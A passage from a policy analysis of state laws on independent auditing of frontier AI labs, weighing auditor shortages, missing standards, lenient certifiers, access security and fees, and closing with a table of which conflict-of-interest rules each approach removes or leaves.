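This shortage is a good reason to phase the rules in, as Illinois is doing, but a weaker reason to drop them. Probably fewer than 20 companies will need an Illinois audit at first, and firms that already audit cybersecurity have until 2028 to hire AI specialists. Guaranteed demand should also attract new firms. The shortage is more serious for tests of the models, especially in biology, because an accountant can't quickly learn to judge whether a virology answer is dangerous. Lawmakers could therefore require yearly audits of records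 before they require outside tests of every risk.

Business groups also say there are no agreed standards for auditors to apply. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards would produce audits of uneven quality. Her concern is reasonable, because AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where suitable ones exist. But California moved the register's opening from 2027 to 2029, a year after the IVO criteria are due, so there is time to write standards before it opens.

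Labs could gain too much influence over whoever licenses their assessors. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, and an agency new to the subject may rely heavily on the engineers. Some amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Those amendments clarified who can act as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information.

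Excluding the labs would deprive the agency of advice from the people who know the systems best, and some of the labs' requests may well have improved the law. A safer arrangement is to let the labs advise in public while officials with no stake in a lab make the decisions. SB 813 helps a little by requiring the agency to publish its criteria and report the working groups' findings to the legislature.

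Licensed assessors might also compete by being lenient. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on labs for income could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Oversight would help, but licensing alone wouldn't be enough, since the Gujarat auditors who reported false readings were certified.

Testers face more pressure to be lenient when a pass is worth more to the lab. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed body had certified its model, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Labs would have had a strong reason to get certified and an equally strong one to choose the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider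 an audit but does not have to accept it as proof. Labs therefore have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to hire an IVO at all.

A regulator could reduce this competition by assigning the assessors, repeating some of their work and publishing each one's pass rate. If one IVO passed 95% of its clients while others with similar clients passed about 70%, the regulator would have reason to check whether the first was too lenient, though the gap alone would not prove it.

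Every outsider with access is also a security risk. Hurel and colleagues divide access into six types, from sending a model questions to using the lab's own computing systems. They match each type to the dangers it creates and assign precautions to the lab, the tester or both. These dangers justify limiting access but not refusing it in general, because many useful tests don't need a copy of the model. The labs already let outsiders in when it suits them, so they evidently consider some of the risk manageable. But compulsory testing would mean more hacking exercises, and the 2026 break-ins showed that these can harm bystanders. Any law that requires these exercises should also require a check that the test network is closed.

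These schemes also cost money to run. *AB 1405* (2025), the California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the register, gives the state agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year. If registration fees had to cover all of that and 50 auditors signed up, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large consultancy could afford that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to, so the register could push out some of the more independent testers. California could avoid this by basing fees on income or having the labs pay.

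The fees would be small for the labs. A levy of 0.05% takes $1 from every $2,000 they invest. Delays could hurt them much more, since a few weeks matter in a race to release a model. The Illinois audit avoids this because it happens once a year and doesn't hold up any release, but that also means it can't stop a dangerous one.

### What each rule removes and leaves

The rules work best together because each addresses only part of the lab's influence. Illinois could improve its law most by having the attorney general assign the auditor from an approved list and receive the full report, though labs could still pay for the audit.

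| Rule | Conflict it removes or reduces | Conflict it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cannot depend on the result (Illinois, SB 813) | A bonus for a favourable finding | Hope of another contract |
| Ban on other financial or business ties (Illinois in part, AB 1405) | Shares in the lab; under AB 1405, harmful business ties as well | Dependence on audit fees |
| Ban on auditing one's own work (AB 1405) | A vendor judging its own fix | A vendor exaggerating faults to sell a fix later |
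| Limits on job moves (AB 1405) | Job talks during an audit; judging one's own recent work for the lab | Hope of a job afterwards |
| Public licensing (SB 813, FRONTIER Act) | The lab as sole judge of competence | Choice of the most lenient licensee |
| Legal right to materials (Illinois) | Some of the lab's power to withhold evidence | Disputes over what is necessary |
| Compulsory publication (Illinois) | Suppression of a whole report | Redactions the lab makes itself |
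| Disclosure by evaluators (AEF-1) | Hidden ties and restrictions | The ties and restrictions themselves |
| Pooled fund that chooses the tester | Direct dependence on one lab's fees | The lab's power to refuse access; pressure from contributors as a group |
| Pooled fund with a legal right of access | Most of one lab's power over its tester | Personal ties, shared beliefs and influence over the fund |
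| Government funding | Dependence on labs and donors | Political pressure; refusal of access unless the law forbids it |
| White House accord | None reliably, because it is voluntary | All of the above |
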